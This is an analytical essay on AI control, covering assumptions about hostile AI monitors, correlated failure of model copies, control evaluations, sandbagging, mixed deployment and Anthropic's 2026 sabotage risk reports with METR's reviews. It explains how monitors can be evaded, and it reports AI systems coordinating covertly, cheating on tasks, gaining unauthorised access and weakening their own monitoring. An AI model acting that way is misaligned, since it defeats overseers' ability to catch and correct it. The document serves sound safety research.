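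*n* ≥ *a* + *r* + 2*b* + 1

A hostile monitor counts twice because it can do either kind of damage. With *a* = *r* = 1, the company's five monitors can tolerate one hostile monitor. If tests showed that *a* was 2, five monitors would no longer be enough. He and Yu's conditions for preventing harm and letting good actions through lead to the same formula, with *e* and *u* in place of *a* and *r*. In both versions, the designer has to assume the number of hostile monitors.

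The two-source rule depends on that assumption. Suppose that training gave the Meta model hostile goals. Three of the twelve monitors run on that model, and each reads a different source, so they could satisfy the rule on their own and approve any fraud. In the experiment, model family did not matter for false approvals, but only because none of the models was trying to approve frauds.

Zanolini tested two stricter rules that would stop a hostile model family, although the experiment contained no hostile monitors:

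| Payment needs approvals from | Attack it would stop | Good payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Two sources | One forged source | 0.9% |
| Two sources and two model families | One forged source or one hostile family | 5.2% |
| More than one family and one source can supply together | One forged source and one hostile family at once | 20.6% |

Allowing for a hostile family as well as a forged source would therefore block over 20 times as many good payments. The actual number would probably be higher, because a hostile family could also refuse to approve good payments. A company has to decide whether the extra protection is worth blocking those payments, but the measurements don't show how likely a hostile family is.

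It could also be too optimistic to assume that only one family is hostile. If several developers rely on the same cheap techniques, a condition that defeats those techniques could leave all their models with hostile goals. The three cheap techniques in Dung and Mai's theoretical comparison are training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. All three are vulnerable to five of the seven conditions it considers. One of those five is that a model starts pretending to share its developers' goals early in training. Dung and Mai judge that this could defeat all of the seven techniques except debate, in which two models argue in front of a human judge, and "Scientist AI", a proposal for systems that answer questions without pursuing goals.

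Measurements of joint error can still rule out some claims. If Haiku and Opus miss the same 5.2% of harmful actions when neither is hostile, a safety case can't claim a lower worst-case rate for similar actions, because hostile monitors could do at least as badly. A low joint error rate doesn't show that the worst-case rate is low, since hostile monitors may have recognised the test and behaved well. A rule engine is easier to trust because engineers can inspect its rules as well as test it, but those checks cover only the fields it compares and assume that the records are genuine.

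Hostile monitors might also communicate, which none of these experiments allowed. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the UK AI Security Institute found that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate with other agents across separate test runs. The same article describes an agent that justified continuing a real cyberattack by pointing to what its peers were doing. If a company tests its monitors in isolation but then gives them all access to the same repository, its tests don't cover failures that arise from communication between them.

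## Why AI control evaluations assume that every copy of the strongest model is hostile

None of the experiments on AI monitors showed how many monitors might be hostile, so the designer still has to assume a number. Researchers in AI control study how to use AI systems safely even if those systems are trying to cause harm. They usually assume that every copy of the strongest model is hostile and test how much harm the copies could still do.

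### Copies of one model share their goals

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which works on AI control, explained the assumption in an interview with 80,000 Hours by comparing AI models with employees. Probably fewer than 1% of Google's staff are spies, so an employee who proposes something sensitive and the one who reviews it probably aren't both spies. With AI models, Shlegeris said, there are "probably either none scheming against you or all scheming against you". In a longer quotation in *The Case for Mixed Deployment*, he limits the claim to copies of one particular model and adds that many of the techniques companies use against spies are therefore of little use.

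A developer trains a model once, producing a single set of weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and runs those weights on many machines. If training gave the weights a hidden goal, every copy has it. Copies are therefore much less independent than Google's employees, who are thousands of people with separate histories. If a company uses five copies of one model as monitors, "one in five of our monitors is hostile" can realistically mean only a one in five chance that all five are hostile, which is much more worrying than having one hostile monitor and four trustworthy ones.

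The argument is weaker for goals that a copy picks up while it works, since two copies may read different documents. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) include scheming that arises from such goals. They worry more about goals in the weights, because scheming that varies from one use to another would stay local and be easier to deal with.

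A rate of bad behaviour doesn't show what share of copies is hostile either. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, which doesn't mean that 2–3% of copies are hostile. Balesni and colleagues describe a model that acts on only one opportunity in 10,000. Every copy of such a model would be hostile, yet a test with 1,000 opportunities would miss it about 90% of the time, and a million opportunities in real work would lead to about 100 harmful actions.

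### What a control evaluation measures

Balesni and colleagues divide the risk from scheming into three probabilities, which they multiply:

risk = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will, if it can) × P(it causes unacceptable harm, if it does)

They think the science behind the middle term is too immature to be the main support for a safety case. A control evaluation in effect sets the first two terms to 1 and measures the third. The talk *AI Control* explains that this approach is attractive because, once researchers assume that a model is scheming, the remaining questions are about what it can do, and those are much easier to answer. *Safety Cases* (2024) compares such arguments with the simpler claim that a model is incapable of serious harm. A control argument also takes into account the restrictions around the model.

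In the test, a "red team" of people plays the part of the hostile model. In *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, Korbak, Clymer and colleagues consider an AI agent that works inside an AI company and might leak sensitive information. The red team builds models that try to leak it in a simulated workplace. The safety case depends on whether the red team brought out the model's full ability, whether the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and whether the developer extrapolates cautiously from the results.

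The red team's failure is weak evidence that the safeguards work unless the team is better than the AI model at defeating them. Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to show this, but they point out that people can try again after a failed attack, while a model in real use would probably be caught.

Control researchers can't estimate how many copies of the strongest model are hostile, so they assume that all of them are and measure what hostile copies can achieve. SIFT's designers had the opposite problem, since they could estimate how many flight computers would break but not how a broken one would behave.

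At least one developer has written the assumption into its safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) quotes version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, in which the company asked for a safety case that would hold "even if the model were trying to meaningfully undermine human control".

### Shlegeris's defence of the worst case

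Shlegeris defended the approach in Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* in January 2025. Besides constant hostility, researchers also assume that the copies can follow a shared plan, work it out without visible reasoning, and know which safeguards are in use. However, they don't assume that the model carries out its plan perfectly. The red team may study typical inputs and practise against the monitor, but it doesn't see the inputs used in the test, so the model has to adapt the plan by itself. In Redwood's early experiments, some harmful programs got past every safeguard, and the researchers counted how often this happened instead of concluding that the safeguards were worthless.

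Shlegeris considers each assumption plausible. A model could learn about a company's safeguards from published reports or from training meant to make it a better employee. A clever person who knows some game theory could often take less than an hour to find a nearly ideal strategy against the safeguards Shlegeris expects. Training a model not to scheme might also remove the clumsy schemers and leave the competent ones. Cryptographers similarly design systems to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about them except the key, although an AI developer may have more control over what its models find out.

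If a safeguard works against well-informed copies that act together, it should also work against confused copies that don't. The measured risk is therefore a cautious estimate, but it can mislead a developer choosing between safeguards. Shlegeris gives the example of using one copy of a strong model to check another. This costs little to run and would probably work very well if the copies can't or won't collude, but it scores poorly in a test that assumes they do.

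The assumptions also simplify testing. Researchers might have to train a model on coordination to find out whether it can coordinate with its copies, and the training could teach it that skill. It is easier to give the model a plan and count how often the plan succeeds. A regulator could require such a test, and a developer would find it harder to pick favourable evidence.

Shlegeris doesn't think that most of the risk lies in situations where all the assumptions hold. The first dangerous models may be less coherent and less competent than the assumptions imply. Shlegeris therefore thought that only about half of control research should make these assumptions. Shlegeris was also less enthusiastic about such research than a year earlier, mainly because AI companies seemed unlikely to produce safety cases that outsiders could check. In one study, researchers needed specialised hardware to calculate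 how often a hostile model should attack, and Shlegeris calls it basically absurd to think that a model could do this unaided. The researchers still assumed that it could, because they knew of no other strategy that was equally principled.

### A monitor too weak to scheme

Phuong (2025), in a talk also titled *AI Control*, describes the aim as safe deployment even if all models are actively misaligned. Something has to check the hostile model's work, and people are too slow and expensive to check all of it, so many designs add a weaker AI model that researchers trust because they judge it unable to scheme.

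*Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, sets out this argument from inability. Its author knew of no reliable test for hidden goals, but thought developers could test whether a model is capable of hiding them. They could ask the model how a hostile model should behave, or what proportion of its code a person reads before the code runs. They would train it on some of these questions and test it on the rest. A model that still does badly is very unlikely to keep up a long deception, whatever its goals. A stronger model may have good goals and still be untrusted, because nobody can rule out that it is scheming.

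This method always selects weaker models as the trusted ones. It gives a reason to believe that the monitor isn't hostile, but a weak monitor is easier to fool.

Balesni and colleagues show the difficulty in a hypothetical safety case for an agent that prepares training data. The first design uses a weaker, trusted monitor, which misses subtle sabotage. The second design's monitor runs on the agent's own model and is better at spotting sabotage. But the evaluation has to treat this monitor as hostile too, and the red team gets the agent and the monitor to cooperate. In the third design, the developer adds probes, small classifiers that look for signs of harmful intent in the agent's internal activity. The figures given for this design are all invented. Automated monitoring misses 1% of attacks, and human reviewers miss 0.5% of those it flags. Half of the attacks that get through fail because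 of the agent's own mistakes, so about 0.75% of attacks succeed.

The third design succeeds partly because the rules of the test changed. The red team is not allowed to train the agent to evade the probes, because Balesni and colleagues think the developer could never win against a red team that could. They rely instead on separate tests of whether the probes work in unfamiliar conditions and whether the agent can evade them. Nobody had validated probes in this way when they wrote the paper.

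Suppose three of the five monitors in the running example run on the same model as the agent. A control evaluation would treat the agent and those three monitors as hostile. A majority vote would then approve any harmful command the agent proposed. If a single objection could block a command, the other two monitors might still stop it, provided the company had grounds to trust at least one of them.

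### How long the inability argument lasts

Google tests for two abilities that a scheming model would need, stealth (getting around basic oversight) and situational awareness (working out and using the details of its own deployment). In one stealth test, the model plays a customer service agent that can work faster by breaking rules, while another system occasionally checks on it. In one situational awareness test, the model can finish its task only if it notices that its settings limit the length of its answers and changes those settings.

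According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro passed one of four stealth tests and three of eleven situational awareness tests. Google concluded that the model had not reached the level at which it might seriously undermine human control. Outside testers found that it had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google still judged severe harm very unlikely because the model lacked the necessary stealth and awareness, not because it had good intentions.

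A hostile model might fail such tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Google found no examples, although some transcripts showed that Gemini 3 Pro had detected that its environment was artificial. The main proposed remedy is to train the model on correct answers to very similar tasks, which makes it hard to underperform deliberately. This assumes that the model can't resist the training. Balesni and colleagues also warn that it would be circular for a developer to cite a model's inability to sandbag when testing for the abilities that sandbagging requires.

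The 2026 results suggest that the argument is getting harder to make for the strongest models. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports that Google saw gains on its misalignment tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro but called the model too inconsistent to reach the threshold. Google gave no details. Inconsistent success is less reassuring than failure, because a model with many copies and many opportunities may need to succeed only once. The 2025 scores are also weak evidence about newer models.

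Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), when a model reaches the threshold, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk and may consider the model's inclinations as well as its abilities and the safeguards. Google can accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous inclinations. A full safety case is necessary only at higher levels, which concern the automation of AI research. This seems less strict than version 2.0, which called for a safety case that would hold for a hostile model.

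Much also depends on whether people can read a model's reasoning. A reader of the GPT-4 essay objected that later models might spread their planning over several steps, and the author agreed that the argument fails if models can think in secret. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that Google DeepMind's stealth tests also measure whether a model can evade a monitor on tasks that need difficult reasoning. If the reasoning became unreadable, they would expect to rely next on AI control. They think tests of a model's goals that a deceptive model couldn't defeat are hugely important but seem very intractable.

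An older model that failed the tests doesn't become more capable with time, so a company could keep trusting it as a monitor unless new tools or prompts brought out abilities the tests had missed. But each new agent would be further ahead of it, and the monitor would probably miss more. Shlegeris concedes that deciding which models to trust is "very methodologically messy", and doubts that the idea of a trusted model will be robust enough when control becomes important.

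### When it helps to deploy different models

If copies of one model are either all hostile or all sound, a developer could deploy several different models in the hope that some are sound. Using several models makes it less likely that all of them are hostile, but more likely that at least one is. *The Case for Mixed Deployment* argues that whether to do this depends on how the danger grows as the share of hostile copies rises.

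The essay's example has ten models, one of which seems more trustworthy than the others. There is a 20% chance that all ten are hostile and a 20% chance that none is. In the remaining 60% of cases, the trusted model is hostile with probability 10% and each of the others with probability 20%, independently. If the developer deploys only the trusted model, the chance that it is hostile is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 26%. The alternative is a mixture in which the trusted model does 19% of the work and the others share the rest equally. The essay gives the first result below, and the others follow from the same inputs:

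| How danger depends on the hostile share | Risk with the trusted model alone | Risk with the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Low until most models are hostile | 26% | 20% |
| In proportion to the hostile share | 26% | 31% |
| One hostile model is enough | 26% | 73% |

In the first row, the chance of catastrophe is the hostile share of the work raised to the fifth power, so it is only 3% when hostile models do half the work. Mixing models then removes almost all the risk it can, leaving the 20% chance that every model is hostile. In the last row, mixing nearly triples the risk.

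*Ensuring safety in mixed deployment* (2026), which replaces the earlier essay, gives a formula for a large number of models:

risk = *c* × [*p*(1 − ε)^η + (1 − *p*)ε^η]

Here *p* is the chance that the training the models share tends to make them hostile, and ε is the chance that any one model turns out the opposite of what that training tends to produce. If all the models are hostile, the chance of catastrophe is *c*. That chance grows in proportion to the hostile share if the exponent η is 1, and slowly at first if η is higher. Suppose *p* is 10%, *c* is 1 and η is 3. The risk is 10% with identical copies and 5.6% with ε = 0.25, but a higher ε increases it again. If η is 1, ε = 0.25 raises the risk from 10% to 30%.

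That increase comes from the assumptions about the models, not from mixing itself. In both essays' examples, the average share of hostile models is higher in the mixture than with the single model it replaces. When danger is proportional to that share, only the average matters, so mixing equally trustworthy models would make no difference. The newer essay also states that any variety increases risk when η is below 1, but this is certain only if *p* is less than one half. With *p* at 90% and η at 0.5, setting ε to 0.5 would reduce the risk from 90% to 71%.

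According to both essays, danger probably stays low until most models are hostile, because one honest model can do a lot of good, such as pointing out a hidden flaw in a program or revealing an ability that the others were concealing. But one hostile model could leak secrets or sabotage research. Which effect matters more seems to depend on the job. One hostile agent is enough to leak a company's secrets if ten agents can all read them, but one sound monitor may be enough to prevent harm when ten monitors check an agent and any of them can block a command.

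One of the essays' proposals uses this difference by having the most trusted model do the work and different models, perhaps including some from other developers, check it. If the worker is sound, a hostile checker can do little harm, and if the worker is hostile, a sound checker may catch it. But a reader of the first essay pointed out that models from other developers may be less capable, which would make them easier to fool.

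Another reader compared a 50% chance that every copy is hostile with a mixture in which a hostile model takes half of the actions. If a fully hostile deployment had a 30% chance of letting the model copy itself out of the company, the first option would carry a 15% risk, and the mixture would be better only if its risk were lower. The reader expected little benefit from giving the hostile model half as many opportunities. They expected a strong, honest monitor to help more, but were unsure whether it would halve the risk and proposed an experiment to find out.

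The developer also needs to know how likely different models are to be hostile together. *Ensuring safety in mixed deployment* suggests asking experts, comparing the models' behaviour, or calculating what fraction of their training steps they share. Developers can at least check how much training the models share. Similar behaviour is weaker evidence, since hostile models may all behave well, and Zanolini found that shared mistakes on ordinary payments did not predict which monitors would fail together under attack. The essay also suggests giving one model different instructions, which is easy but does not change any goals in the weights.

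Different models may not work together even if they are all hostile. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* calls it a mistake to assume that all capable AI systems will collude, and examines what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy. Models from different developers may have incompatible goals and no reliable way to coordinate. This is a reason to expect less harm from several different hostile models than from the same number of hostile copies of one model, but it does not apply to a company whose agent and monitors all run on one model.

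## How Anthropic's 2026 risk reports judge whether its monitors can be trusted

Unlike control evaluations, which assume that the strongest model is hostile, Anthropic's risk reports start by arguing that it probably isn't, and rely on monitors for part of the remaining risk. Anthropic (2025) first made this argument in a pilot report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, from February 2026, develops it for Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic's company-wide *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, gives the same rating.

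Anthropic uses "sabotage" to mean that a model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible" and did not give a probability.

### Four claims that depend on the same limits

Anthropic makes four claims about Opus 4.6:

1. Models trained by its current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals that they pursue consistently.
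2. Its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
4. Opus 4.6 is too limited in hidden reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm while the safeguards are in place.

Anthropic considers none of the first three sufficient alone. These layers of defence could all fail for the same reason. If Opus 4.6 were much better at deception than Anthropic believes, it could both pass the tests and evade the monitors. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's limits are central to many of its arguments, often as the reason to trust a simple test or monitor.

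The evidence for those limits is mixed. In the SHADE-Arena test, a model must complete a secret side task while appearing to do only its assigned work. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. At that rate, a model would almost certainly fail if it needed ten successes in a row, but would have nearly a one in five chance if it needed only one. Anthropic also tried to test whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave so rarely that testing would miss it, but had no confidence in the result because it had not managed to bring out the model's full ability. It therefore had no usable measurement of the kind of hostility that is hardest to detect.

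Anthropic then considers eight ways in which sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as spoiling safety research, poisoning the training data of later models or copying the model out of the company. It rates monitoring and similar safeguards as moderate protection against five of these and weak protection against three. It rates the model's probable lack of hostile goals as strong protection against three and moderate against the other five. The case therefore depends more on Opus 4.6 lacking hostile goals than on safeguards catching sabotage.

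### Who monitors whom

Most of the monitoring covers Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit files and run commands. Employees usually see a command before it runs unless they have already allowed that type of command. Anthropic found this check weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because almost every command is harmless and people stop paying attention. Most users also approve code changes automatically.

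Anthropic therefore checks a sample of the work afterwards, in four stages:

1. A supervisor that runs on Claude Opus 4.5, the previous model, reads at least 10% of code edits and commands for over 90% of employees, along with the earlier actions in the same session. It raises about 10,000 alarms a week.
2. A filter that runs on a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, removes common types of false alarm.
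3. Sonnet 4.5 summarises the rest.
4. A researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

These stages are not redundant. An alarm leads to action only if every stage works, so adding a stage gives the alarm one more chance to get lost. Anthropic tested the supervisor but not the filter, and did not test the whole process from start to finish. The first three columns below give its results, and the last shows the highest miss rate that each result allows with 95% confidence:

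| Test of the supervisor | Cases | Caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated subtle attacks | 187 | 91% | 13% |
| Simple attacks supplied by the UK AI Security Institute | 37 | 100% | 8% |
| Attacks supplied by researchers linked to Apollo Research | 46 | 98% | 10% |
| Real sessions edited to include an attack | 5 | 100% | 45% |

The edited real sessions are probably the most realistic, but there were only five. Nobody revised those attacks after seeing how the supervisor responded, which a determined attacker would do.

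Sampling matters as much as the miss rate. Suppose the supervisor samples 10% of commands at random and recognises 91% of the harmful ones it reads. A single harmful command at the end of a session then has a 9% chance of raising an alarm. Ten such commands in separate sessions have a 61% chance of raising at least one, and fifty have a 99% chance. A harmful command early in a long session is easier to catch. If 19 more commands follow it, the supervisor has an 88% chance of reading it.

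Anthropic argues that a model that needs many harmful actions to succeed would probably fail, because even a handful of clear detections could lead the company to withdraw the model or watch it much more closely. This argument depends on each attempt being a new chance of detection. If the monitor can't recognise a certain kind of sabotage, or deliberately ignores it, fifty attempts are no more likely to raise an alarm than one.

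### Why Anthropic trusts Opus 4.5 to judge Opus 4.6

Opus 4.5 also checks proposed changes to shared code, and it graded some of the tests that Opus 4.6 had to pass. If the two models cooperated, Opus 4.5 could hide evidence from both the tests and the monitoring. Anthropic gives three reasons to think this is unlikely.

Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts in the most important settings. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random or by other methods that did not depend on a model's scores, and found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering. This is direct evidence, but it did not cover every test, and researchers read only a handful of transcripts for SHADE-Arena.

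Anthropic also set up situations in which a hostile monitor might overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. Anthropic saw nothing worrying, but the samples were small and Opus 4.5 did most of the grading. It also tested whether models favour their own work when they know it is theirs. Neither Opus model did, but Sonnet 4.5, which runs the filter, modestly favoured its own work when quality was hard to judge. Favouring one's own work is different from concealing sabotage, and Anthropic treats this test as less direct evidence.

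Opus 4.5's record in real use gives Anthropic some further assurance that it can be trusted as a monitor. Anthropic also relies on this record when it judges Opus 4.6 unlikely to have hostile goals, partly because the two models were trained similarly and Opus 4.5 had shown no such goals. Greater similarity between the models strengthens this argument, but it also makes them more likely to share any hidden goal. Opus 4.6 even learned from transcripts of earlier models early in its training. An older monitor avoids the all-or-none problem of identical copies, but it may still share a cause of hostility with the model it checks.

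Anthropic also expects that copies of Opus 4.6 could not spread a complicated plan among themselves unnoticed, because they would have to send it as text that employees or monitors can read. This argument is more convincing for a plan that takes many steps to explain than for a short signal telling each copy to do something it could work out alone.

The argument therefore makes several assumptions about trustworthy components, and they rest on very different kinds of evidence:

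| Assumption | Main support |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 has no consistent hostile goals | Tests, the record of earlier models and judgement about training |
| It can't hide such goals from the tests | Capability limits |
| Copies can't spread a complex plan unnoticed | Capability limits and judgement |
| Opus 4.5 grades and monitors honestly | Human review of samples and deployment history |
| The supervisor recognises sabotage | Measurement on 275 cases |
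| The filter keeps the real alarms | No test |
| Employees notice and report bad behaviour | Experience and judgement, with only modest testing |
| Human reviewers catch sabotage in shared code | Judgement |
| Other routes to catastrophe resemble the eight studied | Judgement |

Anthropic does not estimate how often the supervisor, the employee and the code reviewer would all miss the same harmful action. The tests of the supervisor can't provide that estimate, just as testing the five monitors one at a time couldn't show how often they would all miss the same action.

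### METR's reviews

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the argument with access to the unredacted text and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak.

METR was "uncertain" about the third claim, that Opus 4.6 could not hide hostile goals from the tests. It expected the model to recognise that many of the scenarios were artificial, including those that tempted one copy to overlook another's bad behaviour. It had also seen misconduct that Anthropic's tests had not caught. On one set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably over twice as often as Opus 4.5. That the tests missed this suggests they could have missed other bad behaviour, although cheating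 on a programming task is much less serious than planning a catastrophe.

METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. Anthropic relied largely on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom in the end said that better tools could turn the model into a substitute for a junior researcher within three months. Five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them. The objection also affects the monitors, because Anthropic trusts fairly simple monitors on the grounds that the model is not capable enough to defeat them.

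METR also pointed out that a signal used to coordinate hostile copies might work on the monitors, so one message could turn both the agent and its supervisor hostile. METR recommended monitoring close to 100% of Claude Code use, having people try to defeat the monitors, and using several different language models for important reviews. Using different models should make collusion harder, but Yang's experiment suggests that they may still miss many of the same harmful actions.

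Anthropic revised its report in response. In a second review, of the 3 March version, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. It accepted the first claim, about what Anthropic's training methods tend to produce, but remained uncertain about the third and kept its warning about signals that might affect monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either review. METR reports that it had to reword only one minor point, which did not affect its main conclusions. METR later criticised another part of the company-wide report more severely, concluding in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that this risk was very low.

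METR (2026) reported in June on a later, direct test of the monitors. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. METR still thought this would be very hard for current models, because monitors would have caught the researcher's notes and brainstorming almost immediately if they could have read them.

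The conclusion depends on models having to plan in text that a monitor can read. METR's first review mentions preliminary results in which Opus 4.5 and other recent models could sometimes evade monitoring with their written reasoning turned off. These results are compatible with the conclusion, because evading a monitor during one task is easier than planning an attack over several weeks. Together they suggest that the monitors could quickly become less reliable as models become able to do more without writing anything down.

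### What weeks without a major incident can show

METR also accepted the rating partly because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations", and would have been less confident otherwise. How much this adds depends on what a hostile model would have done in those weeks.

Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is hostile. If a hostile model would have had a 90% chance of causing a visible incident by then, the clean record lowers the assessor's estimate to about 0.5%. If a hostile model would probably have waited for a better opportunity, and had only a 10% chance of causing a visible incident, the estimate falls only to 4.5%. A clean record can therefore barely reduce the chance that the model is hostile and patient, even when it is strong evidence that the model is not hostile and reckless.

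Anthropic acknowledges that a model might decide it can't risk being caught, and then do nothing or act only in ways that go unnoticed for months. It considers this very unlikely for current models, because it would expect to have seen less competent attempts first. That reasoning is plausible if models become deceptive gradually and Anthropic would have noticed the early attempts.

A large number of users doesn't remove the problem. If people noticed every harmful action, a million uses without a reported incident would put the upper limit on the rate at about three in a million, by the 3/*N* rule. If they noticed only one in 1,000, the limit would be about three in 1,000.

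The record was also incomplete. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems in January 2026, the month before the sabotage report. Anthropic found out in August. The model was taking a security test and had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. This was not the public version in ordinary use, so the incident doesn't directly contradict METR's statement, but it shows that a serious incident could go unnoticed for seven months, even in the developer's own testing.

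Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed this incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic found no other incident as serious. That result is reassuring, but it again depends on a Claude model recognising bad behaviour by other Claude models.

A clean record in one setting also does not carry over easily to another. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the safeguards that normally limit the model's use for hacking. Because of these conditions, the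 high rate in the test is a poor guide to ordinary use, just as weeks of ordinary use would have been a poor guide to the test.

METR's remark about capabilities is better supported. Many users try to get as much as possible out of a new model and have good reason to publicise impressive results, so somebody would probably have found out if Opus 4.6 had been far more capable than Anthropic believed. Public use is therefore better evidence about a model's abilities than about its goals, unless the model deliberately holds back.

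### What changed in August 2026

Anthropic published its next company-wide report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the rating for the sabotage category, now called misalignment in high-stakes settings, rose from "very low" to "low". Anthropic added that the evidence could still plausibly support a "very low" rating.

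The newer assessment focuses on Mythos 5 and a stronger unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, among other limitations, that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, that abilities and inclinations could change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2's capabilities than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. As in February, doubts about capability weaken the case for trusting the monitors.

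The main claims are also worded more cautiously. In February, Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 was "very unlikely" to be able to hide hostile goals from its tests, while in August it thought its models were "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities. It still considered it very unlikely that a model had severe, undetected hostile tendencies that ran through all its behaviour. It bases this on four arguments, drawn from experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to train bad ones, the training process and the alignment tests. None is worded more strongly than "unlikely". Combining them to reach "very unlikely" is reasonable if they can fail separately, but a model good at hiding its goals could undermine both the test results and the record of earlier models.

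Anthropic now also considers separately what would happen if such a model existed, which is the question a control evaluation tries to answer. It judges that its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. This is a useful admission that Anthropic would not claim its monitors and other safeguards could reliably contain the model if every copy were hostile.

The monitoring expanded, and an appendix describes how Anthropic evaluates it, along with classifiers that can block actions during internal use. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that monitoring after the fact still did not cover every employee or all use of sensitive computing clusters. At the end of August, following the security incidents, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that this monitoring now covered most other internal uses of its frontier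 agents. Wider coverage gives the supervisor more chances to see a harmful action, but does not make it better at recognising one.

Another disclosure concerned the automatic filters Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. The Next Web reports that these filters did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. The February report listed such filters among the company's protections while this gap was still open. A missing layer is a simple kind of failure, and measuring how well the filters work would not have revealed it.

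METR also reviewed the August assessment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Such a review can find errors in the reasoning, but it can't independently measure the monitors' performance.

### Safety cases at OpenAI

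OpenAI introduced its own safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. Its layers are similar to Anthropic's, and listing them doesn't establish the maximum number that can fail together.

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to oversee them. When an agent can do this, its misconduct and the monitor's failure have the same cause. In a safety case, multiplying the chance that the agent misbehaves by the monitor's ordinary miss rate would then be a mistake, because that rate comes from tests in which the monitor was still working.

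## How much the answer changes when the assumption changes

The example of the company with five monitors can show how much a wrong assumption changes the result, because every number in it is given. As before, each monitor mistakenly approves 10% of harmful commands, and these mistakes are independent except where we add a common cause.

### One, two and three hostile monitors

Suppose a hostile monitor approves every harmful command. A majority vote needs three approvals, so each hostile monitor leaves one fewer for the attacker to obtain by fooling a sound one:

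| Hostile monitors | Sound monitors that must err | Calculation | Harmful commands that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 5 | 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 | 0.86% |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ | 5.2% |
| 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 − 0.9³ | 27% |
| 3 | None | | 100% |

The risk with two hostile monitors, the majority vote's fault limit, is already about 32 times the risk with none. A safety case that assumes "at most two" hostile monitors allows any of the first three rows, so it should use the highest risk among them, 27%.

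If a single objection blocks a command, each hostile monitor makes harmful commands ten times as likely to pass. The pass rate rises from 0.001% with no hostile monitors to 0.1% with two and 10% with four.

An error in the measured 10% approval rate matters much less. If each monitor really approves 12% of harmful commands, a majority vote passes 1.4% of them instead of 0.86%, and a unanimous vote passes 0.0025% instead of 0.001%.

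### The same 5%, shared or independent

Now suppose that each monitor has a 5% chance of being hostile and that any objection blocks a command. If hostility is independent, a monitor approves a harmful command with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14.5%. All five approve it with probability 0.145⁵, or 0.0064%.

If the monitors are copies of one model, they are probably either all hostile or all sound. The chance that a harmful command passes is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00001, or about 5%. This is about 780 times the chance with independent monitors, although the expected share of hostile monitors is 5% in both cases. Under majority voting, the same change raises the risk only from 2.4% to 5.8%, because majority voting benefits less from independence.

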